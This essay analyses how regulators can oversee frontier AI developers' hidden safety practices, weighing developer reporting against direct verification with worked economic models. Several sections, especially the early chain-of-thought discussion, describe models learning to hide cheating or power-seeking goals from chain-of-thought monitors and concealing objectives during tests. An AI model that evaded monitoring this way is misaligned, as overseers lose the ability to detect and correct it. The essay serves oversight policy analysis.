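# Regulating AI safety practices that only the developer can see: reporting and direct verification

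## What does a developer know about its safety practices that a regulator does not?

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, try to keep those systems from doing harm by testing them for dangerous abilities, monitoring them during training and cutting them off from the internet, among other measures. These measures take money and time, and most of the work happens inside the company, where a government regulator can't see it. The regulator can ask the company to report on the work, or it can check the work itself or send someone it trusts to do so. The choice between reports and checks changes what a company gains by taking precautions, as one small practice in training AI models shows.

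### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can monitor this text, called the chain of thought, by having people or automated systems read it for signs that the model is about to cheat or cause damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more "monitorable" than one that leaves it out.

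Reinforcement learning can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the chain of thought, the score depends partly on how the reasoning looks. A model that writes "I will fake this test result" scores badly. Training can then push it to stop faking results, or merely to stop writing about it, and the developer cannot be sure which. The remedy is to hide the reasoning from the grader. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes this among its guidelines and proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the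 guideline is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitoring.

Hiding a model's reasoning from its graders appears to take little work. Researchers at Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, guess in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a couple of person-weeks would be enough for a process that fairly reliably catches faulty training environments before use. The practice also has a less visible drawback, because reasoning often reveals cheating that the final answer conceals, and a developer that hides it from graders loses some chances to penalise that cheating. Other safety practices plainly take a lot of computing power or time. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' activity adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier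 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and OpenAI says that its safety requirements slow its releases.

Even with the finished model and unlimited time to test it, a regulator may not be able to tell whether the graders saw the chain of thought. If the model's reasoning looks innocent, the model may have nothing to hide, or it may have learned to hide it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals a property during tests leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. They argue that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent.

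The fact that a model is hard to monitor also does not show that its developer let graders read its reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the findings suggest that it can decline for several reasons unrelated to what the grader saw.

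OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought, but *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several versions of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's staff found no clear loss of monitorability, though they could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. A technical error exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had gone unnoticed in two other models. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for this and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Redwood's researchers had relied on the candid reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model and on what they had heard of the OpenAI staff's efforts, and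 neither could reveal a fault in the training of later models.

### What stays private

A *safety practice* is a costly measure that a developer can take to lower the risk from its AI system or to learn about that risk. *Adoption* means carrying out the practice, not just claiming to. OpenAI's policy was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but OpenAI did not carry it out for the affected runs, which shows that a developer can falsely claim adoption without lying.

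*Private information* is something the developer knows and the regulator does not, here mainly whether the developer adopted the practice. A developer does not always know this, however. OpenAI did not know about its own lapse until it built an automated system to look for one. But the developer always has the means to find out, through the training code, the logs and the staff who wrote them. In simple models of regulation, the developer knows whether it has adopted the practice. That is a fair approximation for deliberate choices, such as whether to pay for monitoring at all, and a worse one for mistakes.

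Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* shows how much can stay private even when a developer tries to be open. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and added answers to its most important questions. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but described a case that the public evidence could not rule out. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked down only those, it would have penalized 15 in every million training attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed flat. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also withheld the scale of the training, which strongly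 affects the answer, because that figure is commercially sensitive. The reviewer concluded that a reader who trusts OpenAI will find the evidence reasonable, while a reader who assumes that the company selects what it reports should find it "absolutely not convincing".

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. Developers can also lack information about each other. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI says it makes its own safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

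Economists distinguish two kinds of private information. *Hidden action* is what the developer did unobserved, such as whether it let the grader read the chain of thought. *Hidden type* is what kind of developer or system the regulator is dealing with. For example, a model whose architecture lets it do difficult reasoning without writing anything down is a different type from one that must write out its steps, even if both developers took equal care to keep the chain of thought from their graders. A regulator can hope to change an action by rewarding or punishing it. Punishment can't make an existing architecture safer, though the regulator can restrict the system's use once it learns the type. A regulator that sees only a bad result doesn't know whether it came from carelessness or an unfavorable type.

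A regulator can respond to its ignorance in two ways. Under *reporting*, it acts on what the developer submits, such as test results, incident notices and statements of compliance. Under *direct verification*, the regulator, or someone it trusts, checks whether the practice itself is in place. For the chain-of-thought practice, that would mean examining what the graders received during training. An outside laboratory's tests of the finished model are useful, but they are not direct verification, because the laboratory does not see what the developer did.

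Something close to direct verification began at OpenAI in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes how six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, are to work inside the company for four months. They will assess claims including "Training did not incentivize subversion", and OpenAI is to give them training data, records of interventions in training and access to researchers. The arrangement is voluntary, and thezvi complains that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. A regulator could still use the findings if it trusted the assessors.

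### The order of moves and the two cutoffs

The developer knows roughly what the practice would cost and first decides whether to adopt it. The regulator then receives a report but does not see the decision behind it. It responds by permitting the system, restricting it or penalising the developer. Direct verification adds a check between the developer's decision and the regulator's response. The developer can foresee all these steps, so its decision depends on how it expects the regulator to interpret the report.

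The cost of adopting a safety practice differs between developers. A company with one training system can separate its graders from the chain of thought more easily than a company where dozens of teams build their own training environments, and a two-week delay does more damage when a rival is about to release. The *adoption cutoff* is the highest cost at which a developer adopts the practice. It equals everything the developer gains by adopting, which includes the accidents and embarrassment it avoids and any better treatment it expects from the regulator as a result. The *efficient cutoff* is the highest cost at which adoption is worthwhile for society as a whole. It equals the full value of the harm averted, whoever would have suffered it.

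There is *under-adoption* if the adoption cutoff lies below the efficient cutoff, and *over-adoption* if it lies above. In an example with invented figures, a practice averts expected harm worth $10 million, so the efficient cutoff is $10 million. A developer that gains only $4 million by adopting will refuse at a cost of $6 million, and society forgoes a net benefit of $4 million. A developer that gains $15 million, because the regulator is very generous to adopters, will adopt at a cost of $13 million, and society is $3 million worse off. At a cost of $2 million, both developers adopt, which is efficient. Mistakes happen only when the cost falls between the two cutoffs, so developers make more of them when the cutoffs are further apart.

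Over-adoption means spending more money and time on a safety practice than the added safety is worth. It is a loss even though the extra practice reduces risk, because the engineers, computing power and months it uses could have gone to a precaution that averts more harm, or to bringing a useful product to people sooner. The chain-of-thought practice could become an example. In its review, Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. Models also pick up habits when developers train them on the outputs of earlier models, and pressure on a model's answers can spill over into its reasoning. Either effect may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. Keeping graders away from the reasoning is still worth a couple of person-weeks, but an elaborate programme of certified separation, undertaken because a regulator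 happened to reward it, might not be worth the effort.

### Reports on outcomes and reports on conduct

Developers can report on outcomes, meaning what happened when they tested or deployed a system, and on their own conduct. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that covers both. It lists outcomes such as the results of safety evaluations, incidents that caused damage and near misses under "risks and harms", and the developer's safeguards, monitoring procedures and internal governance under "mitigations".

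An outcome report is only indirect evidence of a developer's safety practice. It may be a *clean report*, which shows no sign of danger, or a flagged one, which does. Careful developers can be expected to send clean reports more often, at least where the practice prevents problems rather than only finding them. But either kind of report can come from a careful or a careless developer, because incidents depend partly on luck. The figures also come from the developer. For example, OpenAI has published a record of how well its successive models predict text, as a step towards a shared measure of progress, but InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the numbers because they come from the company's internal code.

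A conduct report states directly what a developer does. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), for example, explains how the company's safety and security practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The weakness of such reports is that a developer can claim a practice it has not adopted. Suppose that every developer issues one, that regulators treat those who claim a practice more leniently, and that nobody checks. Developers then gain equally from claiming the practice whether or not they have adopted it, so they all claim it, and the regulator cannot tell from the reports which of them have adopted it.

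Suppose the regulator believes, before any reports arrive, that 60 of 100 developers have adopted the practice (again an invented figure). If all 100 claim adoption, 60 of the claims are true, and the regulator's estimate for any one claimant remains 60%. If fear of a leak or a lawsuit keeps a quarter of the 40 non-adopters from making the claim, the regulator receives 90 claims, of which 60 are true, and its estimate rises to 67%. A statement about conduct is informative only to the extent that making it falsely does the developer more harm than making it truthfully. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does the speaker no harm, whether it is true or false.

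Westover (2026) applies similar reasoning to promises in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that a company's promise to stop development once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, but that it can show it is serious by making the sacrifice of slowing down today.

Developers do not behave quite as the simple argument predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own failures to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, and Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report the circumstances in which they did not adopt their internal procedures or found them ineffective. Such admissions are more believable than claims of success, because a developer has little reason to invent a fault. But they are of limited use to a regulator, because they come only from developers that looked for a fault, found one and chose to disclose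 it. When a developer reports no faults, the regulator cannot tell whether it looked hard and found none or never looked.

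## Why might a developer adopt too little when the regulator sees only reports?

Careful developers are likely to send more clean reports, so a regulator that permits every system that passes its tests will reward care without observing it. But the reward may be far too small, because careless developers' systems often pass too. Some practices even make a developer's reports look worse, since they uncover problems that nobody would otherwise notice.

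### A model with one practice and one test

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system. The system has a 30% chance of being dangerous if the developer skips a certain safety practice and a 10% chance if the developer adopts it. Before release, the developer tests the system and reports the result to the regulator. The test flags half of all dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. The regulator therefore knows that a system is dangerous if the report is flagged, but can't be sure that it is safe if the report is clean. These numbers are illustrative.

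Releasing the system is worth W to society and V to the developer. The developer captures the whole benefit, so V = W, but using two letters makes it easier to see who gains what. If the system is dangerous, releasing it does harm worth 10W, all of it to people other than the developer. The regulator knows these values and the cost of the practice, but not whether the developer adopted it.

When the regulator permits a system that is dangerous with probability p, society can expect to gain W and lose 10W × p. The gain and the loss are equal at p = 10%, so the regulator permits a system if it thinks p is 10% or less, and otherwise refuses.

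Of 100 systems that developers build without the practice, 30 are dangerous. The test flags 15 of those 30, and the remaining 85 of the 100 systems get clean reports. Since 15 of those 85 are dangerous, the chance that a system with a clean report is dangerous is 15/85, or 17.6%, which is over the limit. With the practice, 10 systems in 100 are dangerous, the test flags five of them, and 95 systems get clean reports. The chance is then 5/95, or 5.3%, which is under the limit.

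| | Without the practice | With the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of a clean report | 85% | 95% |
| Danger after a clean report | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Expected value to society if the regulator permits clean reports | −0.65W | +0.45W |

If the regulator could see whether a developer had adopted the practice, it would permit adopters with clean reports and refuse non-adopters with clean reports. In this model the regulator sees only the report, so it cannot tell the two apart.

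### A valuable practice with a small reward

With the practice, society gets the benefit of release 95% of the time and suffers the harm 5% of the time, so its expected gain is 0.95W − 0.05 × 10W = 0.45W. Without the practice, permitting release after a clean report would bring an expected benefit of 0.85W and an expected harm of 1.5W, so society does better to refuse, which gives it zero. Adoption is therefore worth 0.45W to society, which is the efficient cutoff. The practice cuts the expected harm by more than this, from 1.5W to 0.5W, but refusal would also avoid the harm, so the gain from adoption is having a system that is safe enough to release.

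Suppose the regulator expects adoption and permits every clean report. A developer that adopts the practice expects 0.95V minus its cost, while a developer that skips it expects 0.85V. Adoption raises the chance of release by only ten percentage points, so the developer adopts only if the practice costs 0.10V or less. This cutoff under reporting is less than a quarter of the efficient cutoff.

Suppose W is $100 million and the practice costs $30 million. If the developer adopted the practice and the regulator permitted clean reports, the developer would expect a profit of $65 million and society would gain $15 million. But once the regulator permits clean reports, the developer can skip the practice and expect $85 million. The regulator foresees this and refuses, so the developer ends up with nothing, although it would have been willing to pay $30 million for an expected $95 million. A promise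 to adopt would not help, because the developer would do better to break it once the regulator relied on it. The developer therefore has reason to welcome a check that could prove adoption.

The cutoffs differ because the test misses some dangerous systems. If it caught them all, every system with a clean report would be safe. Adoption would raise the share of clean reports from 70% to 90%, which would be worth 0.20V to the developer and 0.20W to society. The developer would then make the efficient choice even if no one monitored it.

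Some of the model's assumptions overstate the developer's incentive to adopt the practice, and others understate it. If half the benefit of release went to customers, V would be only half of W, and the adoption cutoff would fall to 0.05W while the efficient cutoff would not change. But a real developer may have to pay for some of the harm it causes, through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Each tenth of the harm that it expects to bear raises its adoption cutoff by 0.10W, because the practice reduces expected harm by W. A developer that bore 35% of the harm would have an adoption cutoff of 0.45W, the efficient level. In this model, it would have to pay 3.5 times what the release was worth to it, which it could not do if that exceeded its assets.

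### How low expectations can prevent adoption

A practice that costs much less than 0.10V can also go unadopted. If the regulator believes that no developer adopts the practice, it estimates the danger after a clean report at 17.6% and refuses everyone. A developer that expects a refusal either way gains nothing from the practice and skips it, so the regulator's belief is correct. This is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and it exists at any positive cost. A practice that costs $1 million and would make possible a release worth $45 million to society could remain unused, because a developer that adopted it would send the same clean report as everyone else.

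At costs below 0.10V, the same practice and test can lead to two outcomes. Either adoption is general and the regulator permits releases with clean reports, or there is no adoption and no release. At costs between 0.10V and 0.45V, only the second outcome is possible, because the developer would skip the practice even if the regulator trusted clean reports.

For costs below 0.10V there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which some developers adopt and the regulator permits some systems with clean reports. The regulator must be indifferent between permitting and refusing, so the probability that a system with a clean report is dangerous must be exactly 10%. If a is the share of developers that adopt, then out of 100 systems, 85 + 10a receive clean reports, and 15 − 10a of those are dangerous. Setting 15 − 10a equal to a tenth of 85 + 10a gives 6.5 = 11a, so a is about 59%.

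Developers must also be indifferent between adopting and not adopting. If the regulator permits a share q of clean reports, adoption is worth 0.10V × q to the developer, and this must equal its cost. At a cost of $5 million, the regulator permits half of the clean reports. Each developer can then expect $42.5 million, compared with $90 million if everyone adopted and the regulator permitted every clean report. Society does worse than if the regulator refused everybody, because the releases bring it no net benefit at a danger of 10%, and adoption has cost an average of about $3 million per developer.

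I wouldn't expect real developers and regulators to settle at 59%.

The figure matters more as a tipping point. If the regulator believes that 60 in 100 developers adopt, it estimates the danger after a clean report at 9.9% and permits every developer that files one. Every developer with a cost below 0.10V then gains by adopting. If the regulator believes that only 58 in 100 adopt, its estimate rises to 10.1% and it refuses everyone, so adoption collapses. A few well-publicised lapses could change the regulator's belief by that much.

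The same threshold matters when developers have different costs and the regulator cannot tell whose costs are high. Suppose the practice costs 70 developers $5 million each and another 30 developers $30 million each. If the regulator permits every developer that files a clean report, the first 70 adopt the practice. They exceed the 59% threshold, so the regulator is right to keep permitting. The other 30 skip the practice and file clean reports anyway. Each of them costs society an expected $65 million, whereas adoption would have brought a gain of $15 million.

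A real regulator may lack the power or the will to take a step as drastic as refusing a whole industry. A regulator that always permits release after a clean report avoids the collapse in adoption, but developers with costs above 0.10V still skip the practice and release their systems.

In this model, a fine for flagged reports looks like a better answer. Adoption cuts the chance of a flag from 15% to 5%, so a fine of 3.5V would add 0.35V to the developer's gain from adopting and bring its cutoff up to the efficient level. If V is $100 million, the fine would be $350 million, and one adopter in 20 would have to pay it through bad luck. The fine would work only because the model gives the developer no way to avoid a flag except by making its system safer, whereas in practice a developer can often avoid one by not looking for problems.

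### Practices that produce bad news

A *discovery practice* is a safety practice that finds problems, such as monitoring or testing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's system has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year, such as an attempt to disable a security control. The developer would notice 20% of such incidents in its ordinary work and 80% with dedicated monitoring, which costs $0.2 million. It must report every incident it finds, and each report costs it $10 million in fines, restrictions and lost customers. Finding an incident is worth $15 million to society, because people can then correct the fault before it does more damage.

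Monitoring raises the chance that the developer finds and reports an incident from 2% to 8%. The extra six percentage points are worth 0.06 × 15 = 0.9 to society, but they cost the developer an expected 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, on top of the 0.2 that monitoring costs. The developer won't monitor, because it would bear a total cost of 0.8 and gain nothing itself.

Part of the developer's loss is not a loss to society, since a fine goes to the state and lost customers may go to a rival. Even if the whole 0.6 were wasted, monitoring would still be worth slightly more than it cost. The developer would reject even free monitoring, because it would still lose 0.6. Its adoption cutoff is therefore −0.6, so someone would have to pay it to adopt. Doubling the penalty to 20 would raise the developer's total cost of monitoring from 0.8 to 1.4. A heavier penalty encourages a developer to prevent incidents but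 also discourages it from finding them.

A regulator that counts reports can punish the wrong company. Suppose that a careful developer monitors its system and has cut its incident rate from 10% to 5%, while a careless one does not monitor and stays at 10%. If the careful developer reports an incident with probability 4% and the careless one with probability 2%, the safer company looks twice as dangerous. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make a related point about AI incident reporting in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that policymakers can learn little about the size of a risk from reports unless they also know base rates, such as how widely a model is used. The regulator would also need to know how hard each developer had looked for incidents.

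*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for incident reporting. In its model, a company that sells an AI system decides how much to spend on reducing the probability of harm. A mandatory reporting channel adds an expected penalty equal to that probability, times the size of the sanction, times the channel's *effective coverage*, the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. The company can lower this penalty by making harm less likely. It therefore spends more on safety than it would without the channel, provided that coverage and the sanction are both above zero and it was not already preventing all harm.

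The monitoring example also shows that better coverage makes prevention more rewarding, if coverage stays fixed. Halving the incident rate from 10% to 5% saves the developer 0.1 in expected penalties when it notices 20% of incidents, and 0.4 when it notices 80%. But Burnat and Davidson treat coverage as given and leave private information out of their model, whereas a developer that monitors its own system largely decides its coverage. Monitoring would cost it 0.2 and raise its expected penalty from 0.2 to 0.8.

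Their paper accounts for part of this problem, warning that a reporting duty contributes little when companies under-report. In the same model, the company also chooses how open its system is to auditing, and it chooses only the minimum that customers require because more openness would expose it to more penalties. A developer that can choose how closely to watch for incidents has a similar reason to do the minimum.

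### Does a duty to disclose discourage investigation?

Economists have studied this problem among sellers who can investigate something before they sell it. A seller must reveal what it learns under mandatory disclosure, but may keep quiet under voluntary disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, from society's point of view, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, because someone who had to announce that there was oil under a field before making an offer for it would have little reason to look for oil.

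Shavell's conclusion about sellers seems to count against the worry about monitoring, but his later paper with Polinsky reaches a more mixed conclusion about dangerous products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how much harm their products cause and can pay to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, firms announce good news and suppress bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent firm may never have investigated. Under mandatory disclosure, firms cannot hide bad news, so information is worth less to them and they acquire less of it.

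A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. A product is equally likely to be safe or hazardous. The firm earns 100 if customers know that the product is safe, 30 if they know that it is hazardous, and 60 if they know that the firm never investigated. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that investigates earns 65 on average, compared with 60 if it doesn't, so the information is worth 5. Under voluntary disclosure, customers distrust silence, and a silent firm earns, say, 50. A firm that investigates now earns 100 if it finds the product safe and 50 if it finds a hazard and stays silent. That averages 75, compared with 50 for a firm that doesn't investigate, so the information is worth 25. If an investigation costs 10, the firm will investigate only under voluntary disclosure.

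Customers then learn about more of the safe products but never hear about the hazardous ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news is worth more than the suppressed bad news. For AI incidents, the bad news usually matters most. If the developer in the monitoring example could keep its findings secret, it would have less reason to avoid monitoring, but society would lose most of the value of 15 unless the developer fixed the fault on its own.

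In one respect, an AI developer has less reason to investigate than the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Those firms can prove good news, for example by having a reputable outsider confirm their test results. A developer that monitors its system and finds nothing also has good news, but cannot prove it through incident reports alone. In the example with invented profits, suppose a firm with good news earned the same 60 as a firm that had not investigated. A firm that investigated under mandatory disclosure would then earn 45 on average, 15 less than one that did not.

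Liability can change the result. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect, because customers know they will be compensated and no longer care about the risk. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care, they find that either rule can again be better. An AI developer that had to pay for all the harm from undiscovered incidents would also have its own reason to monitor, since finding a fault early would save it money.

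A simple duty to disclose is harder to rely on because AI developers usually know more about their systems than outsiders do, even before formal testing. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure leads to the best outcome if buyer and seller are equally well informed before anyone investigates. If the owner starts out knowing more, mandatory disclosure is no longer best, and voluntary disclosure is more efficient under certain conditions.

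Heavier penalties for silence can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or when it is more likely to get caught. This may be because buyers will pay more for an asset if they might later collect damages, which makes silence more profitable. That reason would not apply to a fine that a developer pays to the state, so Dye's result is a reason to design penalties carefully but does not predict the effects of AI regulation.

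### Signs of the problem in AI

AI companies have discouraged some outsiders from looking for faults. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers who expose flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in the public interest. Companies may have other motives for these terms, such as stopping people from misusing a system and calling it research, but the terms still make it less likely that someone will find and report a fault.

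Gailmard and colleagues argue that developers may lack incentives to disclose harmful outcomes, because disclosure could lead to lawsuits, closer regulatory scrutiny, reputational damage or a competitive disadvantage. These consequences make up the 10 in the monitoring example. Their argument concerns reporting, but a developer that expects to face these consequences for anything it finds has the same reason not to search.

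The wording of a reporting duty can make ignorance more attractive. As Gailmard and colleagues describe it, a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. This is reasonable, since companies can't report incidents they don't know about, but it also means that a company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

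Low reporting rates in other fields are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, since an event may go unreported because nobody noticed it rather than because someone kept quiet. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of poor compliance even with mandatory reporting, for example of adverse reactions to vaccines, and add that organisations must be equipped to monitor for an event before they can report it accurately.

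Some companies do benefit from finding an incident, although the monitoring example assumes that the developer gains nothing. OpenAI, for example, built the automated system that revealed its own accidental grading of chains of thought, and then published the finding. A developer may want to fix the fault, or may expect the truth to come out anyway and prefer to announce it first. If such benefits are worth more than 0.8 to the developer, it will monitor despite the penalties. The disincentive is likely to matter most for faults that would badly embarrass the developer and that outsiders would be unlikely to discover.

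### Reporting without penalties

The obvious remedy is to stop punishing developers for what they report. The usual precedent is American aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Gailmard and colleagues say the system's protections include a shield against civil liability and immunity from the regulator's enforcement actions, such as the suspension of a flying certificate. They also say the system has significantly improved aviation's safety culture, citing a NASA report on it. For AI, they propose a safe harbour for companies that report promptly and openly, provided there was no wilful negligence or misconduct.

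In the monitoring example, full protection would remove the expected loss of 0.6, but the developer would still pay 0.2 for monitoring and gain nothing from it, so it still wouldn't monitor. Immunity makes people more willing to share what they know, but it doesn't cover the cost of finding out more. This is less of a problem in aviation, where a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude often knows it already and needs only a safe way to report it. An AI developer may first have to pay for a system that can detect the incident.

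A reward of about 3.4 for each reported incident would cover the remaining 0.2, since monitoring produces an extra 0.06 reports on average. Gailmard and colleagues suggest benefits in kind, such as technical support or access to data from the whole industry. A penalty for missed incidents could also work. If someone else later reveals one in five of the incidents a developer misses, a penalty of 17 for each of those would make monitoring just worthwhile, as long as the developer paid nothing for incidents it reported itself.

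Immunity also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. Without monitoring, halving the incident rate saved the developer 0.1 in expected penalties, and full immunity for reported incidents removes that saving. Excluding negligent companies from the safe harbour would restore some of the incentive, but the regulator would then have to determine whether a company had been negligent, and the company's incident report is unlikely to be enough to establish that. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems may also suffer from under-reporting, even when they shield reporters from liability. They recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for lesser ones.

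A regulator could instead reward developers for testing, whatever they find. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer that tests sufficiently before release and publishes a summary of the results could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. They specify that the testing should be verifiable. Otherwise, a developer could claim to have tested when it had not.

Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how much information firms acquire, because the duty to disclose could not then discourage firms from acquiring it. Existing rules fall well short of that. For example, American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A regulator that wanted an AI developer to detect 80% of incidents would have to specify what adequate monitoring involves and find out whether the developer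 was doing it.

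## When does a developer adopt too much?

In the release model above, a developer that expects the regulator to permit release after a clean report will adopt a safety practice that costs up to a tenth of what release is worth to it. That limit was too low when the developer gained no more from release than society did, but it can be too high when the developer gains far more.

### A prize taken from rivals

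Suppose that release is still worth W to society but 8W to the developer, because most of its customers would otherwise have bought a rival's system. The rivals lose 7W, so only W is new value. The regulator's decision and the efficient cutoff of 0.45W depend on the value to society, so neither changes. The adoption cutoff is still 0.10V, but with V = 8W it is now 0.80W.

If W is $100 million, release is worth $800 million to the developer. Adopting the practice raises the chance of release, and that increase is worth $80 million, so the developer will adopt a practice that costs $60 million. Society gains only $45 million from having a system that is safe enough to release, so it ends up $15 million worse off than if the developer had neither adopted the practice nor released the system. The regulator can't prevent this by examining the report more closely, because by the time the report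 arrives, the developer has already spent the $60 million and permitting the system is the better choice.

The two cutoffs meet when V is 4.5W. Taking business from rivals therefore helps at first, because it strengthens an incentive that was too weak. It does damage only when the developer takes more than 3.5W from rivals for every W of new value, or more than 4W if customers keep half of the new value.

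Economists have studied this gap between private and social gain in firms' decisions to enter a market. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that entry is worth more to the new firm than to society if it causes existing firms to reduce their output, so markets for identical products tend to attract too many firms. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data on 135 American metropolitan markets to estimate the resulting loss, and notes that lower prices or greater variety can offset the effect. Likewise, a new AI model that is cheaper than its rivals, or good at something they do badly, creates value for customers as well as taking sales.

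It is hard to say how much AI developers take from one another. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, also looked at the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in two rival Chinese laboratories, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost little. Investors seem to have expected one developer's gain to be another's loss, but Taboga warns that other news was moving markets on those days and does not claim that the release caused the falls.

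Usage data suggest a growing market. Taboga estimates that on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software companies reach many developers' models, the closed models of four leading American laboratories processed 0.34 trillion tokens (units of text) a week in January 2025 and 13.19 trillion in July 2026. Their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23% because use of other models grew even faster.

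*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses data from the same marketplace to examine where a new model's users came from. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to draw them mainly from Anthropic's previous model, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any visible loss to comparable models. A developer that replaces its own product gains less than the new product's sales suggest, and one that brings new users into the market isn't taking them from rivals. OpenRouter covers only part of the market and leaves out people who use a chatbot through its developer's own app. Still, these patterns don't suggest that a typical release takes several times as much from rivals as it adds. A ratio above 4.5 seems more plausible when several laboratories are about to release similar models and the first to release wins the customers.

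### Errors in measuring thoroughness

In the release model, a developer either adopts the practice or doesn't, but many real practices come in degrees. A developer can spend a hundred hours or ten thousand testing for dangerous abilities, and a regulator that wants enough testing has to judge from a report how much the developer really did. If that judgement is imprecise, a developer may do extra work to make sure it passes, or may conclude that extra work will hardly affect the verdict.

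Let x be how thoroughly the developer carries out the practice. Thoroughness costs the developer x²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to society. The regulator requires the efficient level, x = 1, where a little more thoroughness costs exactly what it is worth. The reported figure is x plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the reported figure is below 1, the developer pays a penalty of 2. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

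If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the developer chooses x to minimise

x²/2 + 2Φ((1 − x)/σ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The first term is the cost of the work and the second is the expected penalty.

| Standard deviation of the error | Thoroughness the developer chooses | Chance of a penalty |
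|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact measurement) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 62% |

With exact measurement, the developer spends 0.5 to reach the required level and never pays the penalty. It would gain nothing by going further, and falling short would cost it 2.

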